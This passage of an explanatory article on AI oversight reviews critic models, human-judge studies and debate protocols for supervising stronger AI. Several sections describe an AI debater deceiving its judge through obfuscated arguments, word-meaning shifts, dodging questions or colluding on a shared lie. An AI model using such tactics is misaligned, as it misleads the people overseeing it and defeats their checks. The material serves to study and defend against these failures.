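| Checks every flag | 93.2 | 5.6 | 1.2 |

Accepting every flag the critic raises adds four points of accuracy, and having the judge check the flags adds about nine more. Most of the gain comes from checking, but the critic reduces the number of answers to check from 100 to 28. The judge must assess more than 57% of the flags correctly to do better than accepting them all. Checking flags cannot catch the four wrong answers that the critic missed.

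Checking each flag is more accurate than obeying every flag, but it lets through slightly more wrong answers because the judge sometimes dismisses a real flaw. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the judge should obey every flag. The official might reasonably do so when a mistake could put lead in the water.

Checking the critic's flags becomes more important as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the critic still flags 80% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. The critic then raises about 18 flags per 100 answers, and only four are correct. Accepting every flag would cut accuracy from 95% to about 85%, while checking them with the same skill would raise it to about 97%. Elasky and colleagues found that AI judges, too, benefited only if they checked the critic's claims and the critic was better than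 them at recognising wrong answers.

Checking also takes time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the AI reviewer that later took over this kind of work at OpenAI. They estimate the value of reporting a problem as:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the reported problem is real. The team accepted missing some bugs to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. When the reviewer could run code and search the whole project, it raised fewer false alarms and caught more critical bugs.

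OpenAI's programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate is only a rough measure of the reviewer's accuracy, since a programmer may ignore a real bug or make a needless change. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

Newer evidence suggests that AI reviewers can keep false alarms rare on short programs. In an earlier study, models that had to explain and fix code rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. When Farrag (2026) repeated the study in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, the reviewers rejected 20.3% under the same scoring. Some of the programs labelled correct were faulty, and after Farrag corrected for this, the figure was 5.9%, compared with 3.7% for reviewers that gave only a verdict. A flaw that looks invented may therefore be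 a real one that the test's makers missed. The study had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people would have recognised the remaining false alarms.

### Human studies since CriticGPT

Later human studies give mixed support to the idea that critiques improve verdicts. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), 32 people answered hard multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English. Some answered alone, some saw two AI answers with their reasoning, and others also saw two AI critiques comparing those answers.

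| Model and subject | People alone | With AI answers | With answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 44% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 44% | 69% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 34% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, English | 34% | 67% | 64% |

Wen and colleagues consider these results encouraging, but most of the improvement came from seeing the answers. Adding critiques raised accuracy by only about two points on average and lowered it in one of the four cases. Each critique also proposed its own answer, so some people may have copied a better answer without checking its objections.

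In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested more directly whether people should see an AI's conclusion or only its evidence. They built an AI fact-checker for sentences written by Gemini. Unlike a pure critic, the fact-checker can also confirm that a sentence is accurate. They focused on 280 sentences where it had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

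People working alone judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. With the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, they reached 73.3%. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did not do significantly better than people working alone. The reasoning and verdict raised accuracy from 71% to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those working alone when it was wrong. People who saw only the evidence did no worse than those working alone, even when the fact-checker's verdict, which they had not seen, was wrong.

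When the researchers repeated the test with more experienced people, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the fact-checker's full output with its confidence score reduced accuracy. An organisation that gives its judges an AI assistant would have to keep testing whether the assistant still helps them.

An AI that cited relevant passages as evidence helped people review court filings more accurately in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). The reviewers checked whether filings in debt cases met legal requirements. With the AI's help, they made 62% fewer errors on one requirement and 47% to 48% fewer on two others, and they usually worked faster. Like checking an AI's answer, the task required comparing a claim with its source, though the reviewers were checking legal filings.

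Critics can also narrow a judge's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs with planted flaws. Developers who started from a GPT-4 review kept 89% of the problems it reported and mostly looked at the parts of the code it mentioned. They found a larger number of minor problems than developers working alone, but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. Even a review that listed every planted flaw saved no time, because the developers still had to check each comment.

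In a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, survey respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely than human ones to dwell on minor issues. They thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors too, but preferred them on six of nine criteria, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026).

Critics may be weakest where an answer leaves something out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, which suggests that a judge could benefit from several critics, though Litvak did not count false alarms or test human judges. The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. If the calculations about the lead pipes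 left out a relevant measurement, several critics might overlook the gap, and an official who checked only their comments would then miss it too.

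## How does debate work, and why should the truth win?

A critic's objection can be wrong, and in the protocols described so far nobody has to answer it. Debate adds an answer to the objection, a reply to that answer, and so on, until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

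### The game move by move

The simplest version has a human judge and two AI debaters, whom Irving and colleagues call Alice and Bob.

1. Alice and Bob see the same question.
2. Each of them states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The instruction might be to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing".
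5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither can profit by helping the other.

Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. Each reply adds a fact that could change the decision, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels sure earlier. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, she should lose, because she has conceded that Bali was better than her first answer.

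Alice and Bob choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood. They may even choose the same answer, in which case they compete to explain it better. In most experiments, unlike in the original proposal, the experimenter assigns one side a wrong answer.

Debate is mainly a training method. Training rewards the AI for answers that survive an opponent's attack, so afterwards it can answer questions without a debate. The town official could still ask for a live debate about the lead pipes, but might also benefit from debates that other people judged months earlier, during training.

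### Why a lie should lose

The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which could hold for some questions and judges but not others.

Suppose Alice gives a false answer. Bob wins if she loses, so he has a reason to look for the flaw. But he may not be able to find it, or to explain it to a judge who knows less than he does. Debate relies on the premise that he usually can. If so, lying loses more often than it wins, and an AI trained to win will learn to give answers it can defend against an equally capable opponent. Honesty on both sides would then be a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

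The judge also relies on the premise when nobody disputes a statement. If Bob can easily refute false statements, a statement he lets pass is probably true. If lies are hard to refute, his silence is weak evidence, because he may have noticed that something was wrong without being able to show it.

Even if the premise holds, training has to reach the honest equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could prevent this. Both AIs become honest, they lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. The debaters must also be about equally strong, or the stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Developers can match their strength by having a model debate a copy of itself.

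Rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest would require an independent measure of honesty, which the developers don't have. That is why they need the debate. Two AIs with a shared reward could also agree on the same lie and both be rewarded for it. Making them opponents removes that incentive, but it also trains them to be as convincing as possible. Irving and colleagues admit that this sounds dangerous, and their main safeguard is the opponent's ability to point out a deception.

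### One path through a tree of arguments

The full case for an answer is a tree of claims. The answer rests on several claims, each of which rests on smaller ones, and an opponent could object to any of them. The tree may be far too large for a person to read, but a debate follows only one path through it. Alice splits her claim into parts, Bob attacks the part he considers weakest, and Alice has to defend that part by splitting it again. The judge rules only on the last small claim, and this ruling decides the whole debate.

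Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrated the process in *Writeup* (2020) with prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. There are eight primes up to 20: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. In this extended version of their example, Alice falsely claims that there are nine.

| Level | Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
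| 1 | 9 primes from 1 to 20 | 5 from 1 to 10, and 4 from 11 to 20 | 5 from 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 5 primes from 1 to 10 | 3 from 1 to 5, and 2 from 6 to 10 | 2 from 6 to 10 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 6 to 10 | 1 from 6 to 8, and 1 from 9 to 10 | 1 from 9 to 10 |

The judge now only has to check whether 9 or 10 is prime. Neither is, because 9 is 3 × 3 and 10 is 2 × 5, so Alice loses.

Splitting her claims differently would not have helped her. The judge can add, so her parts must sum to her total, and if the total is too high, at least one part is too high as well. If she had said eight, every part could have been true and Bob would have had no false claim to attack, so the arithmetic gives the true answer an advantage in this game.

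Each level roughly halves the range, so a debate about the primes up to a million would need only about twenty levels. The judge would do some addition and test one number, without ever looking at the other branches. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's opening move was good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players. That result is evidence about the earlier moves.

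The method works only if Bob knows which part is false. He can count primes, but an obfuscated argument might have a flaw that neither he nor the judge can find with reasonable effort.

Many everyday arguments are also harder to split into parts than a count is. A case may combine a dozen weak pieces of evidence, and refuting one shouldn't defeat it. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the speaker has overstated it. The judge must also accept that one exposed falsehood can decide the debate, even if the same speaker made a more stirring point elsewhere. People may find this unnatural. Competitive debating, for example, penalises a team for leaving any of its opponent's arguments unanswered.

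The last claim may contain words that the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular line. Both sides agree that a certain object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one such functor and that it has only one left adjoint, but Alice denies that this makes the object unique. A person who has never heard of functors can still see that she is wrong. Because she has already said where the first mistake is, she can't retreat to an earlier line. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they leave open whether people can reliably judge such steps.

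### What a judge limited to quick checks could decide

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. This judge can decide more problems when the debaters are allowed to say more.

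| Who speaks | What the judge can decide | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Problems it can solve quickly by itself | P |
| Alice, once | Problems with a solution it can check quickly, such as a completed sudoku | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | Problems where a proposal must survive every possible objection | Σ₂P |
| Both in turn, with more statements allowed for longer questions | Problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory | PSPACE |

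The third row corresponds to the formula

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Alice can win a debate with one statement each if there is some statement *x* she can make about the question *q* such that, for every reply *y* from Bob, the judge *H* accepts her answer. Each further pair of statements adds another "there is" for Alice and another "for every" for Bob. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written as an alternating chain of these conditions whose length is polynomial in the length of the question. For any such problem, a quick judge therefore exists who will always reach the right verdict if both debaters play perfectly.

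PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and as much time as it needs, even if that is longer than the age of the universe. One example is playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited.

A quick judge can supervise such a long calculation by having the debaters repeatedly halve it. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the end and at the midpoint. If the end is wrong, the error lies in the first half or the second half, and Bob says which. Alice then states the memory's contents at the midpoint of that half, and they continue until the disagreement is about a single step, which the judge checks. A calculation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer could feasibly carry out, would take only about a hundred halvings.

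This result assumes a highly idealised debate. Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power and always make the best move, and the judge never makes a mistake. The mathematician can also choose a suitable judge for each problem, whereas a real debate depends on the abilities and prejudices a human judge already has. The theorem offers no guarantee for debaters who play well but imperfectly. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would be nearly honest, but concede that their case for this is "far from a solid argument".

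Random events cause a further problem. If Alice claims that a fair coin came up heads a thousand times in a row, no single toss looks wrong, and Bob can't find an impossible step by repeatedly halving the sequence. In a simulation of the weather or the economy, a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step was plausible but the outcome was very unlikely. The PSPACE theorem still applies if the question fixes all the random events in advance, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real AIs could learn to play that version.

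Some questions will be too hard to settle within the limit on statements. The judge should reward a debater who admits this and can defend the admission. In a debate about a very long game, for instance, Alice might say that a hundred moves won't decide the game, then prove it by holding out for that long. But if the judge accepts such admissions too easily, debaters will learn to claim ignorance about everything.

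Irving and colleagues call the complexity result an analogy. The result makes it plausible that a weak judge can supervise much stronger debaters, but it can't establish that a person is a good enough judge for a given question.

### A first test with handwritten digits

The 2018 proposal included one small experiment, which used images because the language models of the time could not hold a useful debate. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a handful of pixels. One debater named the true digit and the other committed to a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, and it then chose the digit that better fitted those pixels.

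| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Judge after a debate | Debate in which the liar made no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one digit. In the last column, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could switch digits as pixels appeared. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, the honest debater then won only 51.0% of the time. The gain did not come from cutting the judge's choice from ten digits to two, because the researchers let the liar try each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of them won.

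In most of the lies that succeeded, the debater claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules were probably the reason. They let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the writing, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. A debate's rules can thus weaken the truth's advantage by keeping decisive evidence from the judge.

This is at best indirect evidence about human judges. The judge was a simple program, and the debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the search. That made them closer to the theory's perfect players than a trained AI would be. The debaters also couldn't present false pixels, so the judge had to cope only with selective evidence, not false statements.

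Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version of debate in ordinary language. Two people see a photo of a cat or a dog and argue about which it shows before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel per debate. If Alice lies about the colour of a spot, Bob can reveal that spot and win, so if he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob says that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice can answer that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob needs another lie to explain why it isn't. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they only played it informally and published no accuracy figures.

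### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Real arguments are less tidy. Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI had people debate tricky physics questions, with one debater defending a wrong answer. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The researchers therefore made the debaters split their claims and argue about one part at a time, as in the prime example. But a debater could then cheat in another way, by changing what a word meant from one level of the argument to the next.

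Suppose Alice supports her false claim that there are five primes up to 10 by saying that there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob questions the second part, she can say that the range includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. But 5 is also one of her three primes up to 5, so she has counted it twice. If Bob instead objects that her parts overlap, she can say that "between" obviously leaves out 5. Each defence works unless someone compares the two and notices that they contradict each other.

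Bob could try to explain the trick to the judge. He might manage it in this case, but when the concepts are unfamiliar and an argument is limited to 250 characters, the explanation may not fit. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably.

Their remedy is a form of cross-examination. Instead of making an argument, Bob can pick any earlier statement by Alice and ask a question about it. The question goes to a copy of Alice restored to the moment just after she wrote the statement. The copy doesn't know which part Bob later attacked, so it can't choose the meaning that would help most. Bob can ask the same question several times, around ten in the suggested rules, and the judge reads only the exchange he selects.

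When Bob asks what "between 5 and 10" means, Alice's copy has to say whether the range includes 5. If it doesn't, the range contains only one prime, 7, and her second part is false. If it does, her two parts overlap and don't support her total. If different copies give different answers, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. Alice can still try to evade the question, but Barnes and colleagues hope Bob could then quote her evasions against her.

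One of the physics debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a full tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, which increases its "displacement" and makes the tub overflow. If displacement means the volume of ice below the waterline, it does increase, but the tub doesn't overflow because the air no longer takes up space. Displacement could also mean the volume of the ice and trapped air together, which stays the same. The argument works only if the word has both meanings at once, and a copy of the debater that has to define the word before the attack can give only one.

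A developer can easily copy an AI debater by running the same model on the transcript up to an earlier point in the debate. Human debaters can only imitate this, so Barnes and colleagues suggested returning to the earlier round and replaying the debate whenever an answer seemed to have changed. They also proposed teams of two, in which a partner who had left the room would answer from the notes, but they had not tested this.

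In theory, the rule extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP. In the halving game, Alice has to describe the computer's whole memory to the judge. If that description is too long for the judge to read, she has to summarise it, and she can then change what she means by the summary. Cross-examination lets Bob ask her copies about any single detail, which commits her to a complete description without anyone having to write it out.

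However, the rule might make training unstable. A dishonest Alice would want all her copies to give the same answers, but Bob to be unable to predict them, and Barnes and colleagues think the resulting game has no equilibrium for training to reach. They also told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest. That assumption is enough to test whether honesty beats every kind of lie, but both AIs may be dishonest early in training, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them little reason to become slightly more honest.

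### How much the judge has to read

The practical value of debate also depends on how much human attention a verdict requires, because that attention is scarce. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure called Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must read, from the question and transcript combined, to be sure of the right verdict whenever the honest side plays correctly. The measure doesn't limit how much the debaters write.

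One of their protocols shows how the number can stay small. Alice writes out an entire calculation, including the result of every elementary step. Bob either accepts it or gives the position of one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the position, then the result of that step and the two values that went into it, and ignores everything else. For a calculation with *s* steps,

bits read ≤ log₂(*s*) + 3

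If a calculation has about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find the disputed step and three more to check it. A calculation a thousand times longer would add only ten bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this technique cross-examination, although Bob asks no questions and it involves no copies.

Their main result comes from applying the technique to the judge's own work. In an ordinary debate, the judge may need many steps to process the transcript and reach a verdict. Alice can write out those steps as well, and Bob can point to an error in them. The judge therefore needs to read only O(log *n*) bits to decide any problem that debate can efficiently decide, where *n* is the length of the question in bits. Doubling the length of the question raises this limit by only a fixed number of bits. Conversely, any problem that a judge can decide with so little reading belongs to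 PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint allowed for each question length.

The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits, or about 20 for a question of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give "around 20 queries" as a practical example, but the general guarantee allows a fixed multiple of that number. Random spot checks hardly help, because even a judge who is allowed to be wrong a third of the time must read at least log₂(*n*) − 3 bits.

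This suggests that a human judge's workload could grow very slowly while the AIs' work grows enormously. Two AIs could fill thousands of pages with calculations about the town's pipes, and the official would check one line. But the measure counts only what the judge reads, not the effort of understanding it. A computer can check a step from three bits, while the official may have to read several pages to learn what the symbols in the line stand for. Barnes and colleagues had already allowed for this by letting judges look back at earlier rounds for context.

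The bounds also assume that debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so little reading would be enough for judges if the debaters were weaker, and whether debates between actual language models would show the same slow growth.

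## What if an argument is too complex to check?

Debate relies on the honest side finding the false step in a dishonest argument, but Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people who debated physics questions often couldn't find it. Even with rules against dodging questions and changing the meaning of a word, dishonest debaters could build arguments with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

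### An error that neither side can find

An obfuscated argument has many plausible steps, a few of which are false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being false. If one of a million final steps is false, a debater who picks a random path through the tree of arguments will reach it about once in a million debates.

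Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has prime factors. Alice claims that it has none. She picks some number X and says that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't reliably say which, because if he could, he could work out the factors. Alice doesn't know either, but she can keep splitting the ranges, and Bob has to guess each time which statement is false. When the debate was about the number of primes up to 20, Bob could win because he could count them.

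This particular trick might not fool a judge, since Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the test. The physics arguments offered no such clue. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, using a simple recipe:

1. Pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
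2. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it supports your answer.
3. Repeat this many times.

In the end, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer. An AI that wanted to reassure the town official might say that minerals have formed a protective layer inside the lead pipes. It doesn't need to know whether this is true, as long as an honest expert might have said the same.

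Honest arguments can look like this too. Suppose Alice gives a long, correct argument and a dishonest Bob says it contains an error he can't find. The judge again sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it and one who doesn't, and every step that anyone checks seems fine. For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest physics arguments as trees of claims. Each tree had about 30 claims with less than half of it filled in. The largest disagreement about a final claim was between near certainty and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

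### Why limited computing power matters

The theorems about debate assume debaters with unlimited computing power. With that power, Bob could factor RSA-2048 and point to the false statement. A real Bob has limited computing power, and Alice can exploit this. She can split a range with almost no effort, but finding the error may take Bob an impossibly long search. Lying is then easier than refuting the lie, while debate needs refuting to be easier.

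Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only claims that the debater can verify. In complexity theory terms, the class of problems that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE or NEXP to the much smaller MA, in which one side supplies a proof and a judge quickly checks it using random choices. If the debaters had enough computing power to check every step, they could write out the whole argument and have a model that imitates a human judge look for flaws, without any debate.

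A judge could avoid being misled by rejecting every long argument that might hide an error, but would then reject many correct ones too. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% confident in an answer, even if the expert can't write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano think this is much more common than having such an argument. An AI that has learned similar intuitions would have the same difficulty.

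Researchers saw two kinds of argument that a judge might still trust. One is short enough for the debaters to find even a single flaw. The other is robust, meaning that its conclusion fails only if many of its steps are false. Later protocols rely on one or the other.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, deal with obfuscation by making Alice write everything down.

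1. Alice and Bob receive a method for answering the question, in steps that a person could follow. In one version, Alice proposes the method and justifies it.
2. Alice carries out the method and writes down every step. Where a step needs human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
3. Bob checks her work and may point to one step that he says is wrong.
4. If he does, people judge that step alone, and their verdict decides the debate.

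Bob can now find the error because no line summarizes a larger argument that Alice hasn't shown him. A developer training an AI on a long legal contract would only need people to read a few disputed sentences.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. If the method takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs at most on the order of *T* log *T* steps, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used pointing to one step in their 2026 analysis of how much a judge has to read, but they gave the honest debater unlimited computing power too.

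People don't always agree, so in a second version of the protocol, debaters estimate the probability that a person would agree with a judgment. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because of a clear flaw in its methods. She predicts that three quarters of people would see the flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

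This version is practical only if small shifts in human opinion have a limited effect on the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this effect with a number *K*. If the chance of a "yes" from the raters changes by at most one percentage point on every question, the chance of a "yes" at the end changes by at most *K* points. The number of ratings needed grows with *K*², and even when *K* is 1, the published formula gives about 20 million ratings of one disputed step. A usable version would therefore need a much rougher check.

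The main limitation is that the AI must be able to write a complete argument in a form that people can check. Powerful AIs may reach conclusions for which any such argument would be too long to produce.

### Making the liar find the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI that writes software. To satisfy the earlier protocol, the AI would have to supply documentation that already answered every plausible criticism of its code. Their new protocol again follows a single path through the argument, but Bob no longer has to find the false step.

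1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely he thinks each answer is.
2. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability of each, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues with that sub-claim. Alice gains if Bob's next estimates differ from his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
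5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining sub-claim, and the largest payment depends on the verdict.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He then gives every sub-claim a 99% chance of being true while still maintaining that the claim as a whole is false. Alice picks a sub-claim and says that 99% is too low. If a person judged it immediately, she would gain 0.01 when it was true and lose 0.99 when it was false, so on average she would gain

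0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

To make a profit, she would need to know more than Bob about where the error is. Bob only has to express the right amount of doubt. Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) compares the situation to reviewing a program that consists of one giant function. Such a program is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and the programmer probably can't either.

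A dishonest Bob could abuse this. If Alice has a correct argument with 100 necessary steps, he can again say that one of them is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so Alice earns almost nothing by correcting him. The protocol therefore needs Alice to split her claim in a stable way. Take any pattern of errors in which each sub-claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. The split is stable with parameter *ρ* if

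chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

If an argument has 100 steps that must all be true, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make it certain that the conclusion is overturned. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, *ρ* is about 4, because errors would have to affect a quarter of the favourable studies to change the result.

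If Alice is honest and has a stable split whose sub-claims she can answer, her expected reward is at least a certain minimum, whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob can keep her expected reward below that minimum, even when her argument is unstable or obfuscated. An honest Alice who can't find a stable split may also lose, so instability can make the judge miss true answers, but it doesn't help liars.

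The guarantee against lies holds only on average over many questions. Bob is like a weather forecaster whose probabilities no betting strategy can profit from. He can still be badly wrong on a particular question, as the forecaster can on a particular day. That may be good enough for training, where an AI learns from its average reward, but it is less useful to an official with a single question about one town's pipes.

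Bob's strategy also has to be tailored to Alice's, because the theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. The theorem shows that a good Bob of limited size exists for every strategy of Alice's, but the proof's procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. The size limit also grows with 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. With ten sub-claims that factor is about a billion, and with 99 it has 90 digits.

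Earlier versions of the paper had an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who then joined as authors found the error and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

The first attempt to train AIs with this protocol failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used small language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as debaters on QuALITY, the reading test with long stories, and larger models to judge the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the story.

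Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through ordinary training, but their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the weakness of the models. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's labels rather than to win the debate. The debates were too short to test obfuscation. Because the judges were AIs, the experiment provides no direct evidence about human judges.

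### Picking one sub-claim at random

Four of the six authors of the prover-estimator paper later published a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let Bob respond to an argument in one of two ways:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule for combining them, such as a majority vote.
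2. Bob checks whether small errors in the sub-claims could overturn the conclusion too easily. If the argument exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend it by splitting it in turn.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. She says that 66 of the 99 papers are sound and support the assumption. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 papers are unsound or don't support it. Checking one of the 66 at random will find such a paper at least a quarter of the time. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single bad one could overturn the majority, and a random check might find it only one time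 in 50.

| Alice's argument | Bad papers needed to overturn it | Smallest chance that one random check finds a bad one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All 99 papers must support the claim, and they do | 1 | 1% | 99 |

Sensitivity is one divided by the chance in the third column. Li and colleagues call it fractional block sensitivity and show that it is equivalent to the stability parameter *ρ*. When some sub-claims matter more than others, Bob picks the ones that matter more with higher probability, using the probabilities that give him the best guaranteed chance of finding an error.

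With a limit of 4, Alice can use the first argument, but she loses with the second even if all 50 papers are sound. Li and colleagues think this outcome is reasonable when the evidence depends on imprecise human judgement. In their view, people should distrust a conclusion that a single mistake could reverse.

If Bob picks a bad paper, Alice has to defend a false claim in the next round too, and he has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing a false part of it. Over three rounds, his chance of catching her lie is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, the full tree would have 99³ = 970,299 final claims. These figures leave out constant factors and the repetitions needed for a reliable result. Bob would need about 293 debates, each ending in one human verdict, for a 99% chance of catching the lie.

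This reduces the AIs' work. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with a single human verdict, but Alice would have to write out the entire tree and Bob would have to check it.

This guarantee holds for every question and whatever strategy Alice uses, and an honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins. Honesty is therefore each debater's best strategy no matter what the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. However, a liar can win up to 63 of every 64 debates in the three-round example. The official would learn very little from one debate about the lead pipes, and if there were a few hundred, each would need its own verdict.

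### The cost that no protocol can avoid

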